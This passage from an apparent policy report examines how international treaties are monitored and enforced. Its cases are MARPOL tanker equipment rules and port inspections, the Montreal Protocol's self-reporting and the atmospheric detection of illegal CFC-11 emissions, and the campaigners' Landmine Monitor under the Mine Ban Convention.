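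Governments' own reports did little to fill the gap. GAO's *International Agreements Are Not Well Monitored* (1992), a study by the US Congress's audit office, found that fewer than 60 per cent of the parties to the later oil treaty had filed the required reports. About the same share now file declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, noted that the oil treaty reports usually gave only counts, such as violations detected or inspections made. The treaty's secretariat had no authority to verify them. GAO, like Chayes and Chayes, attributed many of the gaps in reporting to a lack of resources, especially in poorer countries.

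### Rules about how a tanker is built

By the early 1970s, American officials had concluded that crews could break discharge limits too easily. Congress threatened to require special equipment on every tanker that entered an American port, whatever other countries did. Under that pressure, a conference in 1973 adopted the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL. It kept the discharge limits and required new tankers above 70,000 tons to have segregated ballast tanks. These tanks have their own pipes and hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil.

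After a run of tanker accidents in and near American waters, a second conference in 1978 extended the requirement to new crude oil tankers of 20,000 tons or more. It also required these ships to have equipment for crude oil washing, which sprays the cargo tanks with some of the cargo during unloading, so that oil that would have gone overboard is delivered to the customer. Existing tankers above 40,000 tons had to have one system or the other, though some could temporarily meet the rule by setting aside certain cargo tanks for clean ballast.

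Segregated tanks, unlike crude oil washing, could not pay for themselves. They added about $5 million to the price of a ship and took up space that could have held cargo. Mitchell calculates a net cost of $1,500 a voyage, whereas an oil company that used load on top properly could save almost $15,000. France and Japan, which built ships, voted against the requirement in 1973, as did Greece, Norway and other countries with many independent tanker owners. Some shipping states accepted it because the world already had a surplus of tankers, so owners would not have to buy new ones for years. In 1978 one analyst predicted that compliance would be "negligible".

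The treaty's first years seemed to support his view. According to IMO, only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it by 1976, and together they had less than one per cent of the world's merchant shipping. It did not take effect until October 1983.

### Two rules for the same ships

Mitchell saw that MARPOL offered an unusually good comparison because its discharge limits and equipment rules applied to the same tankers, in the same years, under the same governments. If power and interest alone decided whether owners complied, they should have complied more with the discharge limits, which were cheaper and which governments had adopted unanimously.

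Almost everyone obeyed the expensive rule. Mitchell used a commercial register to check what equipment the world's large tankers had at the end of 1991.

| Year the tanker was built | What MARPOL required | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 or earlier | Segregated tanks or crude oil washing | 94% |
| 1980 to 1982 | Segregated tanks | 98% |
| After 1982 | Both | 98% |

Mitchell's evidence on discharges is weaker. Surveys by oil companies show that in the mid-1970s their own tankers were releasing about three times what the 1969 limit would allow. Independent operators, which had two-thirds of the fleet, released about thirty times as much as it would allow. But the surveys ended in 1977, a year before the limit took effect. For later years he relies on sightings of slicks, counts of dead seabirds, admissions by shipowners and two American scientific studies. The first study, in 1981,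 assumed that half the world's tankers were exceeding the limit, and the second, in 1989, assumed 15 to 20 per cent. If the second figure is right, about four tankers in five were complying with the discharge limit by then, and compliance with the two rules differed less than it first appears. A register also shows only that a tanker has washing equipment on board, not how often the crew uses it. Even so, the comparison remains persuasive, because the costs should have produced the opposite pattern.

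Mitchell thinks owners would have adopted load on top even without a treaty. Oil companies own the cargo and gain from saving it, and they cut their discharges after oil prices jumped in 1973, well before the law required it. Independent operators changed much less, because they are paid for the oil they load and residue costs them nothing.

Both savings and the rules led owners to adopt crude oil washing. It saved about $9,000 a voyage, and most owners of older tankers who could choose between washing and segregated tanks chose washing. But if money had been the only motive, they would have used load on top, which needed no equipment, and the independents would again have lagged behind. The effect of the rules is clearest for segregated tanks, because owners gained nothing from them and installed them only when required.

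The other rival explanation for compliance is American power. Mitchell accepts that American threats got the equipment rules adopted but doubts that they explain why owners everywhere obeyed. The United States accounted for less than 5 per cent of new tankers, less than 7 per cent of registrations and less than 20 per cent of oil imports, so owners could have equipped only enough ships to serve American ports. That seems broadly right, though an owner might well pay extra to keep a market of that size open to all his ships. American pressure certainly continued to shape the rules. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the United States demanded double hulls on tankers that called at its ports, and in 1992 other governments added a requirement for double hulls or an equivalent design to MARPOL.

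The selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised does not explain this result, since the rule required owners to spend millions of dollars for no return. But the case does not support the view that deep agreements can work without penalties, because an owner who ignored the rule could lose his business.

### What made the equipment rules hold

A tanker that makes ten voyages a year for thirty years gives its captains three hundred chances to break the total discharge limit. Its owner can break the equipment rule only once, when he buys or refits the ship, and the evidence then stays on board for any inspector to find. It makes no difference whether the inspector comes this month or next year. (The same reasoning draws many designers of AI agreements to chips and data centres.)

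An owner who wants a tanker without the equipment also needs a shipyard to build it, a classification society to approve it and an insurer to cover it. Classification societies are private firms that survey ships and certify that they meet technical standards. Shell's John Foxwell told Mitchell that tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance". None of these firms needed to care about pollution to refuse. Classification societies wanted to protect their reputations, and checking for ballast tanks added only a few lines to a survey they already made. Governments could leave much of the checking to them at little public expense.

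MARPOL also gave every port the right to inspect a tanker and its pollution certificate, and to detain a ship that lacked the equipment. This moved enforcement from the flag state's courts to the oil-importing countries, where voters did complain about dirty beaches. Mitchell reports that detention cost an operator several thousand dollars a day. If the figure was $5,000 and a ship lay idle for ten days, detention would cost $50,000. A 3 per cent chance of detention on each voyage would then be enough to deter an owner who saved $1,500 a voyage, even before counting the cost of refitting the ship.

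Mitchell concludes that the rules worked mainly by making violations hard to commit. They also reassured owners, who could see that their competitors were bearing the same expense. Few countries ever detained a tanker for breaking the rules, and none did so before MARPOL took effect in 1983. Owners did not start out violating the rules and then comply once ports began to punish them. The rules also worked without relying on government reports, which four in ten governments failed to file.

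### Port state control

Port inspections began as national programmes that governments later coordinated. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, and each promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that entered its ports. Several of these countries had voted against segregated tanks, but all checked for the certificates. According to Paris MoU records, the share of ships with missing or inaccurate pollution certificates fell from 11 per cent to 3 per cent between 1984 and 1990.

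Since 2011, members have chosen ships by risk instead of aiming to inspect a fixed share of them. A shared database scores each ship on its type and age, the records of its flag state, classification society and managing company, and the results of its earlier inspections. A high-risk ship is due for inspection every five or six months, and a low-risk one every two to three years. A collision or a complaint from the crew can bring inspectors aboard sooner. They start by checking the certificates and walking round the ship, and look more closely if something seems wrong. If they find a serious danger to the crew or the sea, they hold the ship until its owner fixes the problem. A ship they detain repeatedly can lose access to every port in the region.

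The scoring also puts pressure on flag states. The Paris MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists by their inspections and detentions over three years, leaving out flags with fewer than thirty inspections (Paris MoU, 2026). If a country certifies ships carelessly, all owners who use its flag therefore face more inspections, including the careful ones.

Paris MoU members made 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found faults in 9,879 of them, according to *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU*, a summary from IIMS, a marine surveyors' institute. They detained ships 688 times, a rate of 4.18 per cent, and the Paris MoU (2026) reports 19 bans. The detention rate was 4.25 per cent in 2022, 3.81 per cent in 2023 and 4.03 per cent in 2024 (Paris MoU, 2025).

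Inspectors deliberately visit riskier ships, so these rates do not measure how many of the world's ships break the rules. They are also a poor guide to oil pollution, since the common faults include defective fire doors and problems with crew contracts. Comparisons between regions can also mislead. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives a detention rate of only 0.85 per cent from 8,999 examinations, but American inspectors choose their ships differently. The Asian and Pacific programme is the largest of the three, with 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

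### Bypass pipes and paid informants

An equipment rule ensures compliance only when the equipment prevents the violation by itself. Oily water also collects at the bottom of a ship's engine room, on cargo and cruise ships as well as tankers. MARPOL requires large ships to carry a separator that reduces the oil in this water to 15 parts per million before it goes overboard, and the crew must record each discharge. An inspector can see the separator but not whether the crew uses it at sea. Some engineers fit a bypass, known in the trade as a magic pipe, that sends the untreated waste into the ocean. This saves money on filters, labour and the fees that ports charge to take the waste ashore. Before the ship reaches port, the engineers remove the pipe and write false entries in the record book.

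The oil record book did little to stop dumping while governments hoped that captains would incriminate themselves in it. It became more useful once American prosecutors began to bring charges over falsified books. They usually cannot charge a foreign ship with a discharge on the high seas, which is a matter for the flag state, but they can charge it with bringing a false record book into an American port.

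Someone still has to reveal that the oil record book is false, and American law allows a court to give informants up to half the fine. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* found a bypass pipe, left the ship in Southampton and told the British authorities, who alerted the US Coast Guard. Senior engineers had the pipe removed and told their subordinates to lie. Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty and paid $40 million, and the judge awarded the engineer $1 million.

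A reward that large raises p where satellites and port inspectors cannot, because fitting and hiding a pipe usually takes several people, each a possible witness. The penalty is also thousands of times larger than the fines in Mitchell's data. But a seafarer who informs may never find work at sea again, and shipowners complain that the rewards tempt crew members to save their evidence for an American port instead of telling the company at once. The system also depends on one country's courts and on ships that want to trade there, and it is not possible to tell from prosecutions how common the practice is.

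### Tankers with false papers

Port inspection and insurance constrain only owners who need reputable ports and insurers. Since Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, a growing fleet of old tankers has carried it without relying on those ports or insurers, alongside ships that already moved Iranian and Venezuelan oil. Analysts' counts range from several hundred ships to well over a thousand, depending on what they include. Many of these tankers load in Russia, sail past Europe and unload in Asia, so Paris MoU inspectors never see them and they don't appear in the detention figures.

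The operators of some of these ships also forge the documents the system relies on. They may claim the flag of a country that has never registered the tanker, or carry an insurance certificate from a company that could not pay for a spill. Governments that suspect this have limited powers, because international law protects ships that are only passing along a coast. A ship with no genuine flag loses some of that protection, and several European navies have begun to act on that basis.

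In April 2025 Estonia stopped the tanker *Kiwala*, which had no valid flag. Inspectors found forty faults, many of them in its documents, and let it go once its owner had corrected them. That September, French forces boarded the same ship off France's Atlantic coast. It had been renamed *Boracay* and was supposedly registered in Benin. France also let it sail after a few days, though prosecutors charged the captain. In January 2026 the French navy boarded another tanker, the *Grinch*, in the Mediterranean, again on suspicion of a false flag.

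The equipment rules have probably survived this better than the rest of the system. Most of these tankers came from ordinary shipyards after MARPOL took effect, so the required ballast tanks are part of their hulls even if their certificates are false. Maintenance, insurance and the crew's conduct at sea need continuing supervision, and a false certificate can hide the lack of it for years.

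## The Montreal Protocol: self-reported data, trade restrictions and aid

MARPOL lets ports turn away ships that break its rules. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer puts similar pressure on countries by barring its parties from trading the chemicals it controls with states that refuse to join. It also pays poorer countries to comply, and it has a non-compliance procedure, a fixed set of steps for dealing with parties that break its rules. It has no inspectors, and governments judge one another's compliance mainly from figures that each submits. In the 2010s, those figures did not reveal the illegal production of a banned gas for about six years.

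The protocol first targeted chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cheap and stable gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed a framework treaty without any limits, the Vienna Convention, in 1985, and added the protocol two years later. It initially required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later revisions banned the gases, from 1996 in industrial countries and from 2010 in developing ones. They also extended the protocol to HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs and do less harm to ozone. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, which do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. According to the Ozone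 Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

### What governments report

Under Article 7 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol*, each party must report by 30 September how much of each substance it produced, imported and exported in the previous year. Article 3 sets out how to use these figures to calculate a country's consumption, which the parties can then limit. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, with each gas weighted by how much damage it does to ozone compared with CFC-11. If a country makes 1,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22, imports 200 and exports 500, it has consumed 700 tonnes. HCFC-22 does about 0.055 times the damage of CFC-11, so this counts as 38.5 ozone-depleting-potential (ODP) tonnes.

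With this definition, a government can measure the gases at a few factories and at the border, without having to find out who uses them or inspect millions of refrigerators.

Reporting was poor at first. A draft decision that the Ozone Secretariat circulated in 1998 noted that only 88 of 168 parties (52 per cent) had reported their 1997 figures by the end of October 1998. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8*, 194 of 198 parties (98 per cent) had reported their 2024 figures by the same point in 2025, and 170 of them had met the deadline. That is far better than the Biological Weapons Convention, under which 57 per cent of parties file declarations. Aid probably explains much of the difference, because it pays for a national ozone office in most developing countries, with staff responsible for reporting. In 1994 the parties also decided that a developing country that failed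 to supply its basic data could lose its special status, which brings aid and later phase-out deadlines.

Other governments' figures provide a partial check on what a country reports. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) reports that exporters named the destination for 99 per cent of the exports they reported for 2024, and importers named the source for 72 per cent of imports. The secretariat then sent the export figures to the 161 destination countries, which could compare them with their own customs records. This can reveal errors and some smuggling, but not a factory that makes a banned gas and sells it at home, because those sales create no import or export records.

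Governments sometimes report figures that put them in breach. The Czech Republic reported consuming 49.6 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1996, the first year of the ban, and said that much of it went into medical inhalers. The Ozone Secretariat records that the country had imported the chemicals without the exemption it needed, and that the parties found it in breach based on its own report.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

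The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out the trade rules. Parties had to stop importing the original group of controlled substances from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They must also ban listed products that contain the chemicals, and discourage the export of technology for making the chemicals. The negotiators also considered restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. The parties later concluded that this was impractical.

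A state counts as an outsider for any substance whose limits it has not accepted, so it can't join the original treaty, ignore the amendments and still trade freely in the substances they cover. South Korea broke the trade restrictions when it exported 37 tonnes of HCFCs in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a country that had not accepted the HCFC limits. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/16* found South Korea in breach but noted that it had already taken steps to stop.

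Article 4 also lets parties trade with a non-party that submits data, if they agree that it fully meets the limits. A state can therefore escape the ban by changing its conduct, even if it never joins.

### The Multilateral Fund

Threats to restrict trade did not persuade China and India, which had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. They wanted help paying for the switch to substitutes. In London in 1990, industrial countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if both countries joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

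The Fund pays incremental costs, which are the extra expenses the treaty causes. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $2 million on new machinery anyway, but the machinery for a safer gas costs $3 million, the Fund pays the $1 million difference. These payments lower the gain from cheating (g) and raise the loss from being caught (L), because donors can stop paying.

The Fund attaches conditions to large grants. In a 1999 agreement, it promised China $150 million, in yearly instalments over about a decade, to close its CFC factories. Before each payment, auditors working for the World Bank checked production at the plants. The treaty gives nobody the right to inspect a Chinese factory, but China accepted these visits as a condition of the grant. The auditors went only to factories that the government had declared.

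Donors are now giving the Fund less. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), an article from a Rwandan news site, describes the $965 million for 2024 to 2026 as a record. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's technical panel estimated that the next three years would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money and the rest was left over from earlier budgets. The large unspent sum suggests that a shortage of money has not been the only thing slowing projects, but smaller grants will leave the Fund with less influence as the HFC limits tighten.

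### From a query to a decision

Any party can start the non-compliance procedure by sending the secretariat a complaint about another party, with evidence. A party can also report itself, or the secretariat can act on something it notices in the data. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out what happens next, which in the usual case goes like this:

1. The secretariat asks the government to explain the figures and normally allows three months for a reply.
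2. If the matter remains open, the secretariat refers it to the Implementation Committee, ten parties that the full membership elects for two-year terms.
3. The committee, which normally meets twice a year, looks for the cause and seeks an "amicable solution". It exchanges information with the Fund and can recommend a plan with yearly targets. The country concerned may join the discussion but not the drafting of the recommendation.
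4. The committee sends its report to all parties at least six weeks before their annual meeting, which makes the decision.

In 1992 the parties adopted a separate list of measures the meeting can take. Item A is assistance, item B is a formal caution, and item C is the suspension of rights under the treaty, including the right to trade. The committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A secretariat official told the committee in July 2026 that, as far as he knew, it had never done so.

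The parties have handled dozens of cases since the early 1990s. In November 2025 they found four countries in breach for missing data and took decisions on other breaches by five more. The agenda for the committee's July 2026 meeting listed sixteen countries, some only because they wanted to correct old figures.

Many apparent breaches turn out to be reporting errors. Zambia seemed to have exceeded its HFC limit by nearly a quarter until officials discovered that they had counted the gases in refrigerant mixtures twice, once as part of the mixture and once separately. They checked the corrected figures against customs records, and the committee closed the case.

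Saint Vincent and the Grenadines did exceed its limit for 2024, reporting consumption equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide against a limit of 25,280, as tourism pushed up demand for cooling. In January 2025 it restricted imports so sharply that it met that year's limit, but repair businesses struggled to find enough gas. In November the parties rejected its plan to return to compliance by 2035 as too slow. The government raised the import quota again for 2026 and promised to comply by 2027. Both cases fit Chayes and Chayes's account of non-compliance, since neither government seems to have set out to cheat and both needed better administration more than punishment.

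### Russia reports itself

The procedure's first serious test came in 1995. Russia had inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC factories, and its economy was collapsing. In May, Russia spoke for itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. It told the other parties that the five countries could not stop using CFCs by the January 1996 deadline, and asked for more time. The Implementation Committee treated the request as a self-report.

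That December the parties refused to move the deadline. They recommended international aid for Russia but wanted more detailed data and a credible plan in return. They also allowed Russia to export the chemicals only to certain other former Soviet states, which were not to resell them. The meeting adopted these trade restrictions over Russia's objection. There was good reason for them, because smugglers were already bringing cheap Russian CFCs into Western countries.

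The Multilateral Fund could not help Russia, because it serves only developing countries. The money came from a separate fund, the Global Environment Facility, which waited until the committee was satisfied with Russia's information. In 1998 ten donor countries also promised about $19 million through the World Bank to close Russia's remaining CFC factories, and production ended in December 2000, almost five years late. Azerbaijan, Latvia, Lithuania, Uzbekistan and other post-Soviet states received similar timetables and aid.

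This case gives some support to both schools of compliance. Russia lacked the capacity to comply and needed money, as the managerial school would predict. But donors withheld the money until Russia cooperated, and the export restrictions went ahead against its will. It also mattered that Russia had little reason to conceal production, because it could not have received aid for closing factories whose output it denied.

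### North Korea and the first suspension

Thirty years later, the parties could not fund North Korea's compliance. The Multilateral Fund had approved about $23.6 million for the country, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*, but UN sanctions over its weapons programmes halted the projects. In 2019 North Korea consumed 72.27 ODP tonnes of HCFCs against a limit of 70.2. It agreed to a plan to return to compliance by 2023 but missed its targets.

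The figures in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* come from North Korea's own reports. For 2021, it declared HCFC production of 24.81 ODP tonnes against a target of 24.80. By 2023 the target was zero, and it declared 24.77. After several cautions, the parties suspended all HCFC trade with North Korea in November 2025. They had never used this measure, item C, against any country before.

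The penalty may have little effect on North Korea, because no party had reported exporting HCFCs to it since 2021 and only a few had reported small imports from it. North Korea calls the suspension unacceptable and says it cannot comply without the equipment it was promised. The committee is now looking for a way to help that sanctions would permit, such as an online workshop. It is odd that a government as secretive as North Korea's reported its breach at all. Perhaps it hoped to show that it needed the aid, but if so, the suspension gives it a reason to report less in future.

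### CFC-11 and the factories nobody declared

CFC-11 makes excellent insulating foam. After the worldwide ban on producing it took full effect in 2010, governments reported making almost none. Old buildings and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but those leaks should have slowly shrunk.

Scientists can estimate emissions without asking any government. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a known rate, so

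emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes of a gas and loses one part in 52 each year, or about 106,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, someone must have released about 56,000 tonnes that year.

Stephen Montzka of the US weather and oceans agency NOAA and his colleagues used this reasoning in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). The amount of the gas in the air was still falling, but since 2012 only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or a quarter. Changes in air circulation could have caused part of the slowdown, but the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed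 to a new source in the north. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

Within weeks, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, had contacted Chinese foam companies and found eighteen, in ten provinces, that admitted using CFC-11 (*Blowing It*, July 2018). It was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better. These admissions were strong evidence of an illegal market but could not show how much of the global increase came from it.

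Matthew Rigby and colleagues made that estimate in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used measurements from stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 readings peak sharply when polluted air blows in from the mainland. They combined these readings with wind models and traced the extra gas mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, accounting for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The source of the rest was unclear because few other regions had a station close enough to detect it.

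China said it had found only scattered illegal production, but officials checked more than a thousand foam companies, closed illegal production sites and brought prosecutions. The government also built testing laboratories and more closely monitored plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. The seizures it reported totalled tens of tonnes, far too little to explain the measurements.

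Two papers in 2021, one by Montzka's group and one by Sunyoung Park and colleagues, found that emissions had fallen again.

| Estimated CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | Before the rise | During the rise | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 54,000 (2002–2012) | 67,000 (2014–2016) | 52,000 |
| Eastern China | 6,400 (2008–2012) | 13,400 (2014–2017) | 5,000 |

The treaty's own procedures contributed little to the discovery. China's reports showed nothing, customs comparisons could not detect gas that firms made and used at home, and the World Bank's auditors had checked factories that the government already knew about. No public evidence shows that the central government was hiding the trade. It may not have known about it, in which case it could not have reported it. The parties never formally declared China in breach. Exposure seems to have been enough, perhaps because the Chinese government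 had no wish to defend the foam makers. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a government that had ordered the violation itself would respond to exposure.

### The regions without a monitoring station

NOAA and a group of universities and institutes run the networks that detected the CFC-11 emissions for scientific research. The stations on Jeju and Hateruma happened to be downwind of the source. If the factories had been in central Africa or much of South America, scientists would still have noticed the global rise but might never have traced it.

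The parties have since begun to pay for more coverage. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects. It added $1.8 million to run three stations that another fund, under the Vienna Convention, plans to build. Brazil is among the possible hosts, according to Refindustry, a trade news site. But in November 2026, after talks on finance, data-sharing and liability, the parties failed to agree on how the stations should operate in host countries. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off can hardly explain the difficulty, because an air sample reveals no military secrets. A host might, however, collect evidence against its own companies or its neighbours.

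Measurements already contradict the reports on another gas. HFC-23, an extremely powerful greenhouse gas, is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, and factories are supposed to capture and destroy it. Kieran Stanley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world emitted 15,900 tonnes in 2018, whereas the reductions countries had reported implied only about 2,400. The Ozone Secretariat records that the parties asked their expert panels in 2025 to analyse the discrepancy. It remained a year later, when the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share atmospheric estimates voluntarily.

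Campaigners see another warning in the reported figures. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) calculates that between 2014 and 2024 developing countries produced 19,976 ODP tonnes more HCFCs than they consumed, which is more than one and a half times their current annual consumption. Some of the excess may have gone to legitimate buyers elsewhere, so the figure is a reason to investigate but not proof of illegal trade.

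Wider reform has stalled. IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, reports that in 2025 the parties postponed a decision on strengthening the treaty's institutions, and in 2026 they again failed to agree on one. They also disagreed about who should sit on the Implementation Committee, after two Eastern European countries sought the same seat. The parties settled that dispute by consensus at an extraordinary meeting in July 2026, avoiding what would have been the first vote in the protocol's history.

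### Was ozone an easy problem?

Sceptics argue that the protocol worked because it required what states already wanted to do. Their argument fits the United States well. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were still about $1.4 trillion if the United States cut CFCs alone, so it would have lost by cheating. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could develop and sell replacements.

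Some of these advantages came from the treaty. DuPont said in 1986 that it could produce substitutes within about five years, but only if regulation created a market for them. Electronics firms used a CFC solvent to clean circuit boards. Once a phase-out was coming, they found that they could often use water instead or skip the cleaning. Nobody had much reason to look for such methods while CFCs were cheap and legal.

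In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade ban reversed the usual incentive to stay out of an environmental treaty. Normally a country that stays out still benefits from other countries' efforts and can attract the industries they restrict. Suppose a country saves 4 by staying out but would lose 10 if it were cut off from all trade. If members account for 30 per cent of its trade, it loses only 3 by staying out, so it does not join. If they account for 50 per cent, it loses 5, so it joins. The tipping point is 40 per cent, and beyond it each new member gives the remaining outsiders another reason to join. The protocol could not take effect until at least eleven states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which helped to ensure that it began with enough members. The threat to restrict trade was believable because members that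 restricted CFCs at home had their own reasons to keep out imports from factories that had moved abroad.

Barrett's argument is persuasive on why nearly every country joined, but hard to test. The parties never had to cut off a large economy that held out, so there is little evidence of how much the threat mattered. China and India also waited for money before joining. HFCs offer only a limited test. The ban on trading them with outsiders starts only in 2033, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) says that almost all parties have already met their first HFC targets. But governments know that the ban is coming, and the first target for many developing countries was only to stop their consumption from growing.

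The trade ban also doesn't help a government find violations by its own companies. Chinese foam makers used CFC-11 because it saved them money, and a chemical plant that vents HFC-23 avoids the expense of destroying it. The national reports were wrong in these two cases, where firms gained from cheating even though their country had joined the treaty and received aid.

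## The Mine Ban Convention: monitoring by campaigners

Campaigners have deliberately monitored compliance with the 1997 Mine Ban Convention from the start. Every year since 1999, a coalition of campaign groups has published the *Landmine Monitor*, a report on how well governments around the world comply with the ban. By contrast, the scientists who traced CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, who had no official role under the ozone treaty, were not looking for violations.

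An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone touches it or comes near, sometimes decades after the fighting has ended. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, later led negotiations outside the usual UN disarmament forum, where any one country can block a treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the convention in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

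### Duties, deadlines and reports

A party to the convention may never use, make, acquire or transfer antipersonnel mines. It has four years to destroy its stockpile, apart from a small number kept for training, and ten years to clear the mined land it controls. It can ask the other parties for more time to clear land but not to destroy stocks. Mines that only a vehicle sets off remain legal.

Article 7 requires governments to report within 180 days of joining and to update the report by 30 April each year. They must state how many mines of each type they hold, where their minefields are and what they have destroyed. Nobody is assigned to verify these figures on the ground, but the UN publishes the reports, so campaigners can read and dispute them. Campaigners cannot read most declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention.

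Under Article 8, a party can ask another to explain a suspected breach through the UN Secretary-General, and the accused state has 28 days to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the complainant can take the matter to the next annual meeting, or to a special meeting if a third of the parties agree. A simple majority of the parties present and voting can then send up to nine experts to the accused state, at 72 hours' notice and for up to 14 days. The state may protect sensitive equipment and sites, but it cannot veto the mission. On paper, this gives the convention something close to a central verifier, but only when the parties vote to create one.

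For most of the convention's history, parties have avoided these steps and handled allegations through informal talks, which Article 8 also encourages. Since 2014, a small committee of parties has led what it calls a cooperative dialogue with governments under suspicion. The committee also writes to parties about their reports, as it did in March 2025 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025).

### Thailand's complaint against Cambodia

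Thailand made what appears to be the first formal request for clarification on 24 July 2025, the day border fighting broke out with Cambodia. Mines had injured Thai soldiers on patrol, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs told its UN ambassador to notify the Secretary-General of a Cambodian violation and ask Cambodia to explain. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) followed up in August with evidence about four incidents.

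The Nation Thailand's *Thai military* (2025) sets out the army's case. Army specialists identified the mines as PMN-2s, a type Thailand says it has never owned, and found the springs and firing pins in new condition. Thailand had also reported clearing two of the border areas without finding any PMN-2s. The army also quoted Cambodia's Article 7 report, which listed more than 3,700 mines kept for training, some of them PMN-2s.

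The Nation Thailand's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines* reports that Cambodia replied that the mines were old. That is a serious possibility, because armies mined the border heavily in earlier wars. The Article 7 report proves only that Cambodia owned such mines, which was legal, and the claims about the mines' condition come from one side of an armed conflict. Independent experts could examine the mines and the ground around them. In December 2025 the Thai foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, asked for the Secretary-General's help in setting up a fact-finding mission. The Nation Thailand's *Thailand tells Ottawa Convention meeting that Cambodia violated landmine ban* reports that he complained to the other parties that a state could plant mines and "simply deny it without consequence".

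The dispute continued into 2026. In February the Thai navy said it had found another six new PMN-2s in Trat province (The Nation Thailand's *Navy says six new PMN-2 landmines found in Trat border area* (2026)). In November the *Landmine Monitor* still described new use in the border region as unconfirmed, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

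Under Dai's scheme, it matters whether victims can tell that a breach has occurred and who committed it. A soldier who loses a foot knows he has stepped on a mine, but he seldom knows who laid it or when. Coastal states had the same problem with oil slicks with no ship nearby.

### How the Landmine Monitor works

The campaign created the Monitor in June 1998, before the convention took effect. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the Monitor as the convention's "de facto monitoring regime" but stresses that it is not a formal inspection system. Its researchers rely on public information, including Article 7 reports, statements at meetings, news coverage and social media, and send governments questions. They sometimes visit affected countries but do not report from war zones.

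More than a dozen researchers covered over 30 countries for the Monitor's 2025 edition, and a central team worked on the text from January to October. A committee of five campaign and aid organisations reviewed the content with senior editors and staff before publication. The Monitor publishes its annual report and country profiles online and invites governments to send corrections. The review can catch errors, but the reviewers all belong to organisations that want the ban to succeed. Readers can partly allow for this by checking the footnotes, which identify the source of most claims.

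Nine governments, the Holy See and private donors helped to pay for the 2025 edition, so the Monitor takes money from states whose conduct it judges. The United States restricted its contribution to subjects such as casualties and clearance, so its money did not fund research on who makes and uses mines. The editors still criticised the United States for sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, after a US moratorium on exports that had lasted more than thirty years.

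Lack of access limits the campaigners more than lack of money. South Korea, which has not joined the convention, says it has made no new antipersonnel mines since 2011. When the Monitor asked whether it had made any in 2025, the defence ministry declined to answer, though it had answered in earlier years, according to OhmyNews (2026), a South Korean news site. The Monitor's researchers could report the refusal but had no right to visit the factory.

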